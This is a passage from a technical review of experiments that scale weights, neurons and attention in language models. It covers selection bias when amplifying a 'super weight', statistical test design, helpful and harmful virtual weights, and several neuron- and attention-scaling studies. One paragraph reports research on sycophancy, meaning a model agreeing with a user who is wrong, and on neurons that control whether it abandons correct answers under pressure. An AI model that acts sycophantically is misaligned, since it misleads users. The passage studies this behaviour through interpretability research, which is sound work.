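A more realistic model assumes that scaling steadily shifts the margin between two options in one direction, so each affected answer changes at a particular factor and stays changed. As s rises from 1, the net number of correct answers goes up or down at each of these factors, like a random walk. A random walk is about twice as likely to reach a given height at some point as it is to end above that height, however many factors are checked along the way. If 3% of the answers have changed by the time s reaches the largest factor searched, the expected peak gain is 0.12 percentage points, and the chance of a peak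 of at least 0.39 is about 1%. If 10% have changed, that chance is 17%.

Llama-7B had the largest gain of the four models, at 0.39 points. If 3% of the answers change, the probability that chance alone would produce a gain at least this large in one or more of four independent models is about 4%. The other three gains, of 0.04 to 0.10 points, are smaller than the peak gain expected from chance alone.

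### The case for a real effect

In every sweep, including the six on quantized models, at least one scaling factor improved accuracy. The improvements mostly occur over a continuous range of factors rather than at isolated points.

Both observations are weaker evidence than they seem. Selection rules out a loss in any of the ten sweeps. All ten also used the same questions, and six used quantized copies of models from the first four. Continuity is weak evidence because a random walk tends to stay on one side of its starting point. About 20% of the time, it spends at least 90% of its length above the start. A curve could therefore easily stay above the original score from s = 1 to s = 2 without a real benefit.

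The gain of 1.35 points in one quantized version of Llama-7B is much harder to attribute to chance. Even if a fifth of all answers had changed, the gain would be more than three times the standard error of 0.40 points. Selecting the best of a few dozen factors is unlikely to produce a gain that large. But amplifying the super weight may only have repaired damage from rounding, so the gain is weaker evidence about whether training left that weight too small.

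LAMBADA provides the best evidence of a real gain in the unquantized models. All four improved on it, by 30, 22, 5 and 15 answers, for a total of 72. If 3% of answers changed and each model's results were independent, the standard error of that total would be 25. Choosing the scaling factor with the best average score should have inflated the total only slightly, because a LAMBADA question affects that average about a fifth as much as a SciQ question does. The effect of super weights on stopwords could also plausibly explain the gain. But LAMBADA stands out only after looking at all seven tests, and the models were tested on the same passages, so their results may not be independent. Three of the four models also got worse on HellaSwag, which is almost twice as large.

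Amplification likely has some effect, because training does not push the slope of a benchmark score to zero, but the direction and size of that effect are uncertain. Enlarging the super weight probably helped Llama-7B slightly on these kinds of questions, but by less than 0.39 points, because choosing the highest score tends to select one raised by chance. For the other three models, the data are compatible with a small gain, a small loss or almost no change.

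### Designing a sound test

The simplest way to avoid selection bias is to choose the factor on one set of questions and measure the gain on another. If amplification has no effect, the expected gain on the second set is zero, no matter how many factors were tried on the first. Splitting every test in half would raise the paired standard error from 0.15 to 0.22 points. Swapping the halves and repeating the procedure would measure the gain on every question and recover much of the lost precision.

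Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *BEFORE THE FLIP*, show why such checks matter. They studied a model that answers questions about images and chose, for each question, which groups of weights to store more precisely. On 1,024 separate questions, this selection did not outperform both controls, which shuffled the choices.

A scaling experiment also needs controls. The experimenter could pick 99 random weights of similar size from the same matrix and run the entire search on each, including the choice of the best factor. By luck alone, the super weight would have a larger held-out gain than all 99 only 1% of the time. However, scaling most ordinary weights would change hardly any answers, and their gains would be close to zero for that reason alone. A second set of controls should therefore apply random disturbances large enough to change as many answers as the super weight does. This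 comparison is necessary to establish whether amplifying the super weight improves answers more often than an arbitrary disturbance of the same strength.

The results should include how many answers changed from wrong to right, and how many from right to wrong, on every test. Readers can then apply McNemar's test, a standard paired test that *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) traces to 1947. It uses only the changed answers and measures whether they split more unevenly than expected from fair coin tosses. Questions that share a passage need a further correction because their results are not independent. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the usual estimate.

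The technical settings must also stay fixed. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) found that changing only the batch size (the number of questions a model processes at once) from 32 to 8 changed whether the model answered correctly on a median of 4.2% of items. Some of its tests require written solutions, where small numerical differences can grow, so the rate may be lower for multiple-choice scoring. An experimenter can measure the rate directly by running the unaltered model with several batch sizes and question orders, as *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) does for compressed models.

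Miller's formula for statistical power gives the number of questions needed to detect a true gain δ four times out of five, at the usual 5% threshold:

n = 7.84 × f/δ²

If 3% of answers change, detecting a gain of 0.1 points would require about 235,000 questions, roughly ten times as many as the seven tests contain. For the average score across those tests, the smallest gain detectable with the same reliability is 0.43 points, slightly more than Llama-7B gained.

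Probabilities contain more information than right-or-wrong scores, and Miller recommends using them where possible. In a scaling experiment, the natural measure is the gap between the log-probability of the right option and that of the best wrong one. If amplification really helps, the average gap should widen on held-out questions, and the improvement should vary smoothly with s. LAMBADA has no fixed options, so the log-probability of the missing word can replace the gap there.

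The experimenter should also report the loss on ordinary text. If the loss falls at the same scaling factor that raises accuracy, the super weight was probably too small for next-word prediction in general. If the loss stays flat, the gain on the tests could still be real, but the evidence for it would have to come from the held-out answers and the controls.

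## Measuring whether each weight helps or harms

Benchmarks have too few questions to show whether a small gain from enlarging one weight is real, but researchers can measure the loss on far more text. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) used up to a billion tokens in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* to test whether individual connections in a small transformer lower its loss or raise it. They found that the trained model predicts text slightly better without some of its connections.

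### Virtual weights

The model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 channels. Its stored weights are hard to interpret individually because each token's information is spread over many channels. Turner and colleagues therefore multiplied the stored matrices together to get virtual weights, each of which gives the direct effect of one interpretable unit on another.

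For example, the model stores 256 numbers that the token "IN" adds to the residual stream, and another 256 that convert the residual stream into a score for "E" as the next token. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives one virtual weight, which is the amount "IN" contributes directly to the score of "E" whenever "IN" is the current token. The amount is the same in every text because the model has no normalization layers.

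The units are tokens, positions, output scores and features. The 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions add up to 5,120 possible inputs. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so Turner and colleagues trained a transcoder, a network that approximates the feed-forward block using 4,096 features. Most of these features are inactive at any one token.

| Connection | Number of pairs | Virtual weights (millions) |
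|---|---|---|
| Input to output score | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 |
| Input to feature | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 |
| Feature to output score | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 |
| Input to output score, through four attention heads | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 |
| Input to feature, through four attention heads | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 |
| Attention from one input to another, in four heads | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 |
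| Total | | 331.4 |

Training cannot set all these connections independently. The 21 million virtual weights in the first row depend on only about 2.1 million trained numbers, so strengthening a useful connection also changes others. When a model represents more features than it has channels, the features must overlap, which researchers call superposition. Turner and colleagues define interference weights as virtual weights that pass through these shared channels and are irrelevant or harmful to predictions.

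Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied the effect in small artificial networks in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. One network passed 100 features through 20 channels. They trained two copies from different random starting points. The useful connections were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other, as expected of accidental by-products.

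### Effectiveness and helpfulness

The effectiveness of a virtual weight is how far it moves the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. Turner and colleagues estimate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without the weight:

effectiveness = ½ × average of Var_p(a)

Here a lists the amounts that the weight adds to the tokens' scores, and Var_p is the variance of those amounts when each token counts in proportion to its probability. If the weight w feeds only one token's score, the formula becomes

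effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of x²p(1 − p)

where x is the activation of the unit the connection starts from and p is the probability of the token it leads to. A large weight has little effect if its target is never plausible when its source is active. Take an invented weight of 1 that leads to a token with a probability of 0.0001. With x = 1, its effectiveness is 0.00005. A weight of 0.5 that leads to a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.02, which is 400 times as high.

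Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is absent. A helpful weight has a positive value and a harmful one a negative value. For a weight that feeds one token's score, removing it changes the loss at a single position by

log(1 − p(1 − e^(−xw)))

plus xw if the target is the token that actually comes next.

The invented weight of 0.5 raises its target's probability from 0.13 to 0.20. When the target comes next, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.42 nats, the unit of loss for natural logarithms. When another token comes next, removing it lowers the loss by 0.08 nats. The weight therefore helps if its target comes next more than about 16% of the time and harms if it does so less often.

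For weights that feed directly into the output scores, effectiveness is the curvature term of the expansion in s at s = 0, which Le Cun and colleagues called saliency. Effectiveness is never negative, but helpfulness also includes the gradient term, which can be positive or negative, so only helpfulness can distinguish good connections from bad ones.

### From "IN" to "utions"

The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". Each possible next token's score is the sum of three contributions, one directly from the current token and its position, one from attention and one from the feed-forward block. The direct contribution is largest for "Mrs", the attention contribution for "ely" and the feed-forward contribution for "ATION". But all three are fairly high for "E", so it has the highest total.

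The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to an output score connects it to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this connection affects the predictions, it makes them worse. The harm is small because other contributions keep "utions" improbable. The connection's effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective connections from "IN".

Sorting the connections from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size moves "utions" far down the list. "T" and "E" rank first and second, and the other top targets are also upper-case endings that could plausibly follow "IN".

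The size of a weight is sometimes a good guide to whether it helps. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest virtual weights lead to the Chinese full stop and to fragments of Chinese characters, and these connections are helpful. But for a feature for the ends of French and other European words, the largest weights lead to Arabic-script tokens. Sorting by effectiveness moves those down the list, but several of the most harmful connections remain among the helpful ones.

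### Helpful and harmful weights across the model

Turner and colleagues found helpful and harmful weights throughout the range of sizes. To see how effectiveness relates to helpfulness, they sampled 1,111 virtual weights from all six groups, with extra coverage of the extremes, and measured each one's effect on the loss over a billion tokens. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss. Moderately effective weights were some helpful and some harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. Within each group, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

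Turner and colleagues explain that training tends to correct the weights that affect the output most and puts little pressure on those that barely affect it. Their measure of helpfulness also contributes, because removing a weight that already has the best possible value raises the loss through the curvature term, even though the weight's gradient is zero. A highly effective weight can count as harmful only if its gradient is large enough to outweigh that term, and training tends to eliminate such gradients.

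In a separate random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness and 12.7% had no effect, which leaves about 40% with a negative average. Many of these averages are too close to zero for their sign to be certain. In total, the harmful effects were about a thirteenth the size of the helpful ones.

### Removing many weights at once

Testing whether every virtual weight helps took too much computation even in this model, so Turner and colleagues removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text they had not used in the scoring. The intact model has a loss of 3.38 nats.

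| Share of virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 29.4 |
| 45% | 0.00015 | 29.4 |
| 70% | 0.011 | 29.7 |
| 85% | 0.070 | 31.5 |

They round the last rise up to 0.1 nats. Removing the smallest virtual weights first did far more damage at every level. The remaining 15% is still about 50 million connections, many more than the model has parameters. Performance suffered badly when only 1% remained.

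The experiment shows that the model can do without most of its virtual weights at once, but it doesn't show how much the model would gain from losing only the harmful ones. The gains from removing weights individually may not add up, because connections can interact. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to testing weights one at a time. They rebuilt a toy model from Olah and colleagues that passes 128 features through 16 channels, and trained a ranking of its virtual weights by repeatedly keeping different numbers of them. Keeping only the highest-ranked weights gave a lower loss than the full model, so removing interference weights together improves predictions, at least in that toy network.

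### How much data a sign requires

It is hard to tell whether a weight helps or harms on average because the same weight usually helps at some tokens and hurts at others. Turner and colleagues plotted the effect of removing individual weights, measured on batches of 16,384 tokens, and the results were spread widely around zero. Even weights that were clearly helpful on average appeared harmful in some batches.

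Yu and colleagues' seven tests have 22,848 questions, not many more than the tokens in one batch. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so if a question carried as much information as a token, a billion tokens would give a standard error about 200 times smaller than the seven tests would. The billion-token sample was also about ten times as large as the model's training text.

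These figures describe ordinary weights, and a super weight has a far larger effect. Zeroing the one in Llama-7B raised the loss by more than five nats, so a short passage is enough to detect the increase. Large samples matter when measuring the much smaller changes in loss that enlarging the super weight may cause.

Such a large sample can make a negligible effect statistically significant. Turner and colleagues therefore treat any effect between −ε and ε as practically zero. They call a weight helpful if the 95% confidence interval for its effect lies entirely above that range, and harmful if the interval lies entirely below it. If the interval lies entirely inside the range, the effect is practically zero. Otherwise, it is uncertain.

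The scale for ε is based on how much the model has learned. Guessing evenly among 4,096 tokens would give a loss of 8.32 nats, and the model's loss is 4.94 nats lower. Divided equally among 331 million virtual weights, that improvement is 0.000000015 nats each. An experimenter who scales a single weight could likewise decide in advance how large a gain must be to matter.

### Virtual weights and stored weights

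Editing one stored number cannot delete the connection from "IN" to "utions". Each of the 256 numbers that produce the score for "utions" takes part in 29,696 virtual weights, including connections from tokens that "utions" does follow. Harmful virtual weights can therefore remain at a minimum of the loss, where no small change to any stored weight would help. Their existence does not imply that Llama-7B would improve if some stored weight were removed, let alone enlarged.

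*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) directly measured the effect of zeroing single feed-forward weights in four small transformers, two of which were trained with about 98% or 99% of their weights forced to zero. Zeroing some weights changed the loss by more than 0.001 nats, while zeroing others changed it by less than 0.000001, too little to distinguish from numerical noise. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary model with about 70 million parameters, zeroing any one of the sampled weights changed the loss by less than 0.0001 nats.

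Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report the size of these changes but not whether the loss rose or fell. One of their tests, though, suggests that stored weights can also have mixed effects. They had a language model write short descriptions of the contexts in which each weight matters, then restored the weight only outside those contexts. For some weights in the sparse models, this gave a higher loss than leaving the weight out everywhere, so those weights were evidently harmful in the contexts where they were restored.

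The transformer Turner and colleagues studied is also tiny; Llama-7B has more than 2,000 times as many parameters. Training stopped while the small model's loss was still falling, so longer training might have weakened some of its harmful connections. Repeating the measurement in a large model would take a great deal of computation, as Olah and colleagues point out, because ten million features would have 100 trillion possible connections.

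### Between removal and enlargement

Helpfulness compares only two scaling factors, s = 0 and s = 1. The formula for a weight that feeds one score also gives the loss at other factors. The following table applies it to the invented weight of 0.5, whose target has a probability of 0.2 each time:

| How often the target follows | Change in loss when the weight is removed | Scaling factor with the lowest loss |
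|---|---|---|
| 15% | −0.007 | 0.30 |
| 18% | +0.008 | 0.74 |
| 20% | +0.018 | 1.00 |
| 25% | +0.043 | 1.58 |

The weight in the first row is harmful, but shrinking it is better than removing it. The weights in the other three rows all count as helpful, but the best scaling factor is below 1 for one, exactly 1 for another and above 1 for the last. We therefore can't tell whether enlarging a weight would improve the model just from knowing that the weight is helpful.

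Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make a similar point about neurons and attention heads. They gave four chat models statements to judge as true or false, and paired each statement with a version with the opposite answer. They moved the values of the one or two neurons most responsible for the verdict in steps, from the normal level to the level in the paired statement and then beyond it, rather than only zeroing them. Zeroing a neuron corresponds to a different point on this scale for each statement.

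Between the two normal levels, the contributions of most later units tested changed almost linearly. Lines fitted at three points predicted two intermediate points with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. Contributions could also change sign. One later neuron in Llama-3-8B-Instruct normally reduced the right answer's lead by 0.10, but increased it by 0.25 after a large enough change to the main neuron. So whether one part of a model helps or harms can depend on how strongly another part is active.

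## Scaling neurons, attention and layers

Enlarging one weight in Llama-7B raised its average accuracy by at most 0.39 points, and part of that gain was probably chance. Researchers who scaled whole neurons or attention heads have reported gains of ten points or more. Scaling a neuron can affect the model more than scaling one weight, since in Llama-7B it has the same effect as scaling all 4,096 weights in the neuron's column of the down projection. These researchers also use examples of a task to decide what to scale, whereas the search for super weights needs only an arbitrary prompt. Most of them change activations while the model runs rather than the stored weights, so they can use a different factor for each task.

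### One factor or several

The members of a group can share one scaling factor or each have their own. In an invented example, two neurons have columns with summed sensitivities of −0.02 and +0.01, each neuron has a curvature term of 0.04, and there is no cross term between them. By the second-order estimate, the best separate factors are 1.5 for the first neuron and 0.75 for the second, which together lower the loss by 0.00625. The best shared factor, 1.125, lowers the loss by only a tenth as much, and doubling both neurons raises it by 0.03.

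Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, used gradient descent to learn separate factors for scaling activation vectors. In their example, a model continues "Rome is in" with "France", and they try to make it prefer "Italy" by multiplying a few activation vectors each by a single number. Their training objective rewards factors that swap the two answers, leave other tokens unaffected and change as few vectors as possible. On artificial tasks, scaling worked about as well as adding new vectors to the activations and needed far fewer changes. A factor can strengthen, weaken or reverse what a component already contributes, but cannot supply information the component lacks.

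### Amplifying neurons that respond to a task

In *Selective Neuron Amplification*, Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora (2026) ran GPT-2 Medium, an old OpenAI model with 345 million weights, on examples of a task and on neutral sentences. Within one layer, they selected the neurons whose average activation rose most on the task compared with the neutral sentences, and multiplied those neurons' outputs by the same factor. They describe factors from 1.5 to 3.0, but their main sweep ran from 1.1 to 2.4. The sweep combined 12 factors, 24 layers and seven group sizes, from three to 25 neurons, for each of 12 tasks in arithmetic, poetry, programming and logic.

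Gains here are percentage changes in the probability of the correct next token. On the three arithmetic tasks and the two harder poetry tasks, that probability started below 0.07 and rose by 27.85% on average and by 70.3% at most. On the other seven tasks, it started above 0.10 and rarely rose by more than 7%. The rank correlation between the starting probability and the gain was −0.76 (95% confidence interval −0.92 to −0.35).

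Akhtar and colleagues think that the neurons for familiar tasks are already active enough, while those for arithmetic exist but contribute too little. Part of the pattern comes from the measure. A small increase δ in a token's score raises its probability p by a proportion of about δ(1 − p), so the same increase produces half as large a percentage gain at p = 0.5 as near zero. This cannot explain all of it, because the programming tasks started between 0.32 and 0.51, where an increase that produces a 28% gain near zero should produce one of 14% to 19%. They gained only 3.2%.

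A large percentage gain can still leave the right answer very improbable. On the arithmetic tasks, the right answer's probability started between 0.003 and 0.026, so even a 70.3% increase would raise it to 0.044 at most. In absolute terms, the 3.2% gain on programming is larger than a 27.85% gain on arithmetic. Akhtar and colleagues also do not report amplifying random neurons for comparison. This matters because a disturbance that only made the model less certain would raise the probability of many unlikely tokens, including correct ones.

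Akhtar and colleagues measured accuracy on SST-2, a task of labeling film reviews as positive or negative. Among the 66 reviews with the least difference between the two labels' probabilities, accuracy rose from 34.8% to as much as 93.9%. Among the 45 with the greatest difference, it did not change in any of 60 configurations. The best results needed a scaling factor of about 12, and the researchers found them by trying configurations on the same 200 reviews they used to measure accuracy. They had identified ten neurons for positive reviews and ten for negative ones, but do not explain how they decided which group to amplify for a given review. If they used the correct label, the gain would not measure the model's ability to classify.

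Amplifying neurons can improve performance on one task while reducing it on another. Multiplying 15 arithmetic neurons in layer 8 by 2.5 lowered a poetry score by 8 to 12 percentage points, while amplifying poetry neurons in layer 21 had no meaningful effect on arithmetic. Akhtar and colleagues attribute the difference to depth, since a change in layer 8 passes through every later layer. Another possible reason is that the poetry neurons are nearly inactive on arithmetic prompts, so multiplying them would change little.

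### Ten neurons that affect corrections

A neuron can respond strongly to a task without affecting the answer, so *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) ranks neurons by the product of two quantities. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, the first quantity is how much the neuron's activation changes between a question with a correct premise and one with a wrong premise. The second is how strongly the neuron's column in the down projection favours "No" over "Yes". Zeroing the 50 highest-ranked neurons in Qwen3-4B reduced the gap between the scores of the two answers by 80%.

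In the smaller Qwen3.5-2B, doubling ten neurons raised the number of factual corrections on 200 TruthfulQA prompts from 104 (52%) to 176 (88%). After the change, 24 answers failed, so at most 24 got worse and at most 120 changed in total. The gain of 72 is therefore more than six standard errors, too large for sampling error alone.

Zeroing 20 neurons reduced the number of questions on which the model abandoned its answer under pressure from 11 of 30 to none, but it also made the model worse at correcting a false claim in a single exchange. Liu and colleagues describe the neurons as a circuit for second-guessing, which suggests that they control how readily the model challenges a claim, including its own. A model that challenges more claims will correct more false ones but may also reject more true ones, so testing whether doubling makes a model more truthful requires true premises as well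 as false ones.

### Scaling attention to the first token

Han, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroTuning*, scaled the attention that heads give to the first token, which is usually an attention sink. If a head gives that token a share a₀ and another token i a share aᵢ, a factor γ changes them to

a₀′ = γa₀ / D

aᵢ′ = aᵢ / D

where D = 1 + (γ − 1)a₀. Dividing by D makes the shares sum to one again.

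Suppose three tokens have attention shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With γ = 2, these become 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06. With γ = 0.5, they become 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14. The second token always gets three times as much attention as the third, so γ changes the later tokens' total contribution but not their relative importance. The effect is stronger in heads with a larger a₀. Setting γ = 2 shrinks the other shares by 37.5% when a₀ is 0.6, but by about 5% when a₀ is 0.05.

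Han and colleagues first scaled each head separately to find out whether more attention to the first token raised or lowered accuracy. They then took the more common of the two kinds of head, scaled the top 40% of them and searched for the best γ on 500 labelled examples. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, accuracy rose on all 14 tests:

| Test | Task | Unaltered (%) | Scaled (%) | Gain (points) |
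|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | Subjective or objective text | 44.6 | 66.6 | 22.0 |
| SST-2 | Positive or negative review | 73.2 | 91.6 | 18.4 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false questions on a passage | 69.6 | 82.4 | 12.8 |
| TREC | Type of question | 14.0 | 26.2 | 12.2 |
| CB | Whether a hypothesis is true | 82.1 | 89.3 | 7.1 |
| SST-5 | Sentiment in five grades | 45.4 | 52.0 | 6.6 |
| AQUA | Mathematical word problems | 25.7 | 30.4 | 4.7 |
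| LogiQA | Logical reasoning | 39.4 | 42.8 | 3.4 |
| MathQA | Mathematical word problems | 33.6 | 36.6 | 3.0 |
| MR | Positive or negative film review | 89.2 | 92.0 | 2.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 77.6 | 80.4 | 2.8 |
| PIQA | Physical reasoning | 83.6 | 85.4 | 1.8 |
| MMLU | Exams in many subjects | 67.4 | 68.8 | 1.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 84.6 | 86.0 | 1.3 |

The average gain was 11.7 points on the seven classification tests and 2.6 points on the seven multiple-choice tests. Much of this difference may come from the answer format. The model had to write one of the permitted labels, and on SST-2 it sometimes wrote "neutral" instead of "positive" or "negative". Qwen-2-7B's accuracy on SUBJ rose from 13.0% to 54.4%, but guessing between SUBJ's two labels would score about 50%.

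Worked examples in the prompt also teach the format, and they leave less to gain from scaling. On BoolQ, one example raised the unaltered Llama model's accuracy from 69.6% to 80.4%, and scaling then added only 2.0 points. Across four tests, the average gain from scaling was 6.4 points with no examples, 1.8 with one and 3.1 with two.

Most scores in the table are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests tests of 500 questions. Han and colleagues also used 500 questions to choose the heads and the factor, and they do not state whether these were separate from the test questions. If the two sets overlapped, choosing the heads and the factor this way would have inflated the gains. The 1.4-point gain on MMLU is only seven more correct answers out of 500, compared with 92 more on SST-2.

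A second version of the method chooses the heads and γ without labels, by minimizing the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions. Entropy is low when the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens. This version raised the average score on five tests from 59.0% to 67.0%, compared with 67.5% for the version with labels. Because it did not use accuracy to choose the settings, selection for correct answers cannot explain its gain, which makes this result the best evidence that scaling attention to the first token improves the scores.

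Using the same factor for every task works much less well:

| Treatment of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Classification average (%) | Multiple-choice average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 59.7 | 58.8 |
| γ = 0.6 in all heads | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| γ = 2 in all heads | 62.2 | 58.6 |
| Searched γ in all heads | 64.6 | 60.5 |
| Searched γ in selected heads | 71.4 | 61.5 |

Doubling attention to the first token raised SST-2 accuracy to 86.2%, while multiplying it by 0.6 lowered accuracy to 53.8%. On MMLU, doubling it lowered accuracy from 67.4% to 65.6%. Han and colleagues suggest that larger factors help with tasks that depend on the whole text, because they reduce the influence of misleading individual words, and that smaller factors help with tasks that depend on one passage. The formula supports only part of this explanation, since it keeps the proportions among all later tokens the same within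 each head.

Like Akhtar and colleagues, they found the largest effects where the model was uncertain. On SST-2, the method corrected more than 80% of the errors the unaltered model made with confidence below 0.5, but almost none of its most confident errors. Close decisions flip easily under any disturbance, so a fair comparison would also count the uncertain correct answers that became wrong.

### Why scaling keys is more fragile

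Fast attention software often does not expose the attention shares, so an experimenter must scale something else. In each head, a token's query vector q and the first token's key vector k₀ determine a score

z₀ = q · k₀ / √d

where d is the length of the key vector. The softmax function turns the scores into shares in proportion to their exponentials. Scaling attention directly multiplies exp(z₀) by γ before normalization. Scaling the key multiplies z₀ itself by γ, so the exponential becomes exp(γz₀). This is the same as multiplying the first token's attention by exp((γ − 1)z₀) before normalization.

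For a head with z₀ = 5 and a first-token share of 60%, the two methods give very different results:

| γ | First-token share, attention scaled | First-token share, key scaled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% | 11% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 1.5 | 69% | 95% |
| 2 | 75% | 99.6% |

Doubling the key leaves only 0.4% of the attention for the rest of the text, so the head's output is almost entirely the first token's value vector, which is the content the head reads from that token. In Han and colleagues' tests, key scaling followed similar trends to attention scaling within a moderate range, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range.

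Key scaling also affects queries unequally. If z₀ is negative, enlarging the key lowers the first token's attention instead of raising it, whereas direct scaling always moves the attention share in the intended direction.

### Learned factors and the random-neuron control

In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) tested whether the choice of neurons to scale matters in two models that process images and text. The models answered questions about images, read text in them, wrote captions and matched captions to images. The researchers used 7,000 images to find important neurons, 2,000 to learn scaling factors and 3,000 to test the result.

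To find the neurons, they disrupted the attention heads that mattered most for a task and measured which neurons then contributed less to the correct answer. They learned a separate scaling factor for each selected neuron while keeping the model's weights fixed. The training objective also penalized changes to the model's original predictions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

| Treatment | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
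|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 57.23 | 62.59 |
| Selected neurons doubled | 57.73 | 62.91 |
| One searched factor for selected neurons | 58.70 | 63.11 |
| Learned factors for random neurons | 57.18 | 62.53 |
| Learned factors for selected neurons, no penalty | 57.80 | 62.81 |
| Learned factors for selected neurons, with penalty | 59.46 | 64.03 |

These scores are averages of four measures, multiplied by 100. Doubling captured less than a quarter of the gain from learned factors in both models, as one would expect if the best factor varies from neuron to neuron. Without the penalty, learned factors did little better than doubling in LLaVA and slightly worse in Qwen. The penalty probably prevented the factors from fitting peculiarities of the 2,000 training images.

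The random-neuron control, with the same number of factors learned from the same images, produced no average gain. Training just any small set of factors therefore would not have improved the scores, so the location of the neurons must matter.

Random neurons influence the output much less than the selected ones, so the random-neuron control does not rule out every alternative explanation. Masking the top 1% of neurons in LLaVA lowered scores by 18.4% on average, while masking a random 1% lowered them by 1.2%. As with single weights, a stronger control would change as many answers as scaling the selected neurons does. The results do not show that the selected neurons were too weak, since learned scaling factors can be below 1 and so weaken a neuron.

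Wang and colleagues scaled only neurons from the group whose removal did the most damage to each task. They appear to have measured that damage on the test images, so their choice of neurons may have slightly inflated the test scores, even though they learned the factors on separate images. The average across four new datasets is a cleaner check. With the learned factors unchanged, it rose from 0.510 to 0.515 for LLaVA and from 0.570 to 0.573 for Qwen. Learning new factors from 20% of the new data raised the averages to 0.526 and 0.579, while scaling random neurons again gave no gain.

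The reported significance levels are less convincing. For question answering, Wang and colleagues report an average advantage of 1.25 points over doubling, with a standard deviation of 0.96 across resampled sets of 500 questions and a p-value below 0.001. If the resampled differences are roughly normal, about 10% would fall below zero, which implies a two-sided p-value near 0.2. The full test has six times as many questions, so the evidence is stronger than a p-value of 0.2 implies, but the reported figures are inconsistent.

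### Random factors in each layer

Researchers can also use scaling to damage a model in a controlled way. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's mistakes with those of people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers altered one of the 40 layers of LLaVA 1.6, a vision-language model with a 13-billion-weight language component, and then asked it to name pictures.

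They selected between 10% and 100% of the layer's hidden units, in ten steps, and changed the weights connected to those units by the rule

w′ = w × (1 + ε)

where ε is random noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. They used ten values of σ from 1.1 to 2.0. With 185 pictures and 50 sets of random numbers for every combination, the experiment comprised 37 million naming attempts.

This noise is severe, even though the average factor is 1. At σ = 1.1, about 18% of the weights change sign, and only about a third of the factors fall between 0.5 and 1.5. At σ = 2.0, about 31% of the weights change sign. The noise also increases the weights' root-mean-square size by a factor of √(1 + σ²), which is about 1.5 at σ = 1.1 and 2.2 at σ = 2.0. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of making the weights larger from that of making them inconsistent.

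The mildest settings lowered the share of correct names by only about 5 to 10 percentage points. They alter a tenth of the units in one layer, and the residual stream still carries the contributions of the other 39 layers. The most severe settings left only 10% to 25% of the names correct, and in most of the other cases the model invented a word or gave no answer.

Yang and colleagues sorted the model's responses into eight categories and compared them, picture by picture, with those of 88 patients. In six categories, including correct answers and words of related meaning, the model and the patients tended to respond alike to the same pictures, with rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.50. The other two categories, real words that only sound like the target and invented words unrelated to it, showed no significant correlation. Yang and colleagues had predicted this difference because the model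 selects words by meaning but has no stage that assembles their sounds.

Changes to layer 22, just over halfway through the model, produced the greatest contrast between categories. The two halves of the 50 random sets gave almost the same results for each picture, so the results do not depend on one unusual set. A single accuracy score would not have shown these differences between kinds of error.

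### Size of gain, choice of factor and harm

| Study | What they scaled | Factor | Main result | How they chose the factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akhtar and colleagues | 3–25 neurons in one layer | 1.1–2.4 | +28% in the correct token's probability on low-probability tasks | Sweep, no separate test described |
| Liu and colleagues | 10 neurons | 2 | +36 points in corrections | Doubling |
| Han and colleagues | First-token attention in selected heads | One per task | +11.7 points on classification, +2.6 on multiple choice | 500 labelled examples, separation from the test unclear |
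| Wang and colleagues | A subset of the top 1% of neurons | One per neuron | +2.2 and +1.4 points | Learned on 2,000 separate images |
| Yang and colleagues | 10–100% of one layer's units | Random | Loss of 5–10 points at the mildest settings | Fixed grid, no gain sought |

The number of scaled values does not predict the gain. Scaling ten neurons by a common factor changed the correction rate by 36 points, while scaling many attention heads raised multiple-choice accuracy by less than three. The largest gains are in how a model responds, such as whether it challenges a claim or uses a permitted label. Gains on tests of knowledge and reasoning are mostly a few points. Only Wang and colleagues clearly learned their factors on separate examples. Their gains are also modest, though several times larger than the best gain from scaling one weight in an unquantized Llama model.

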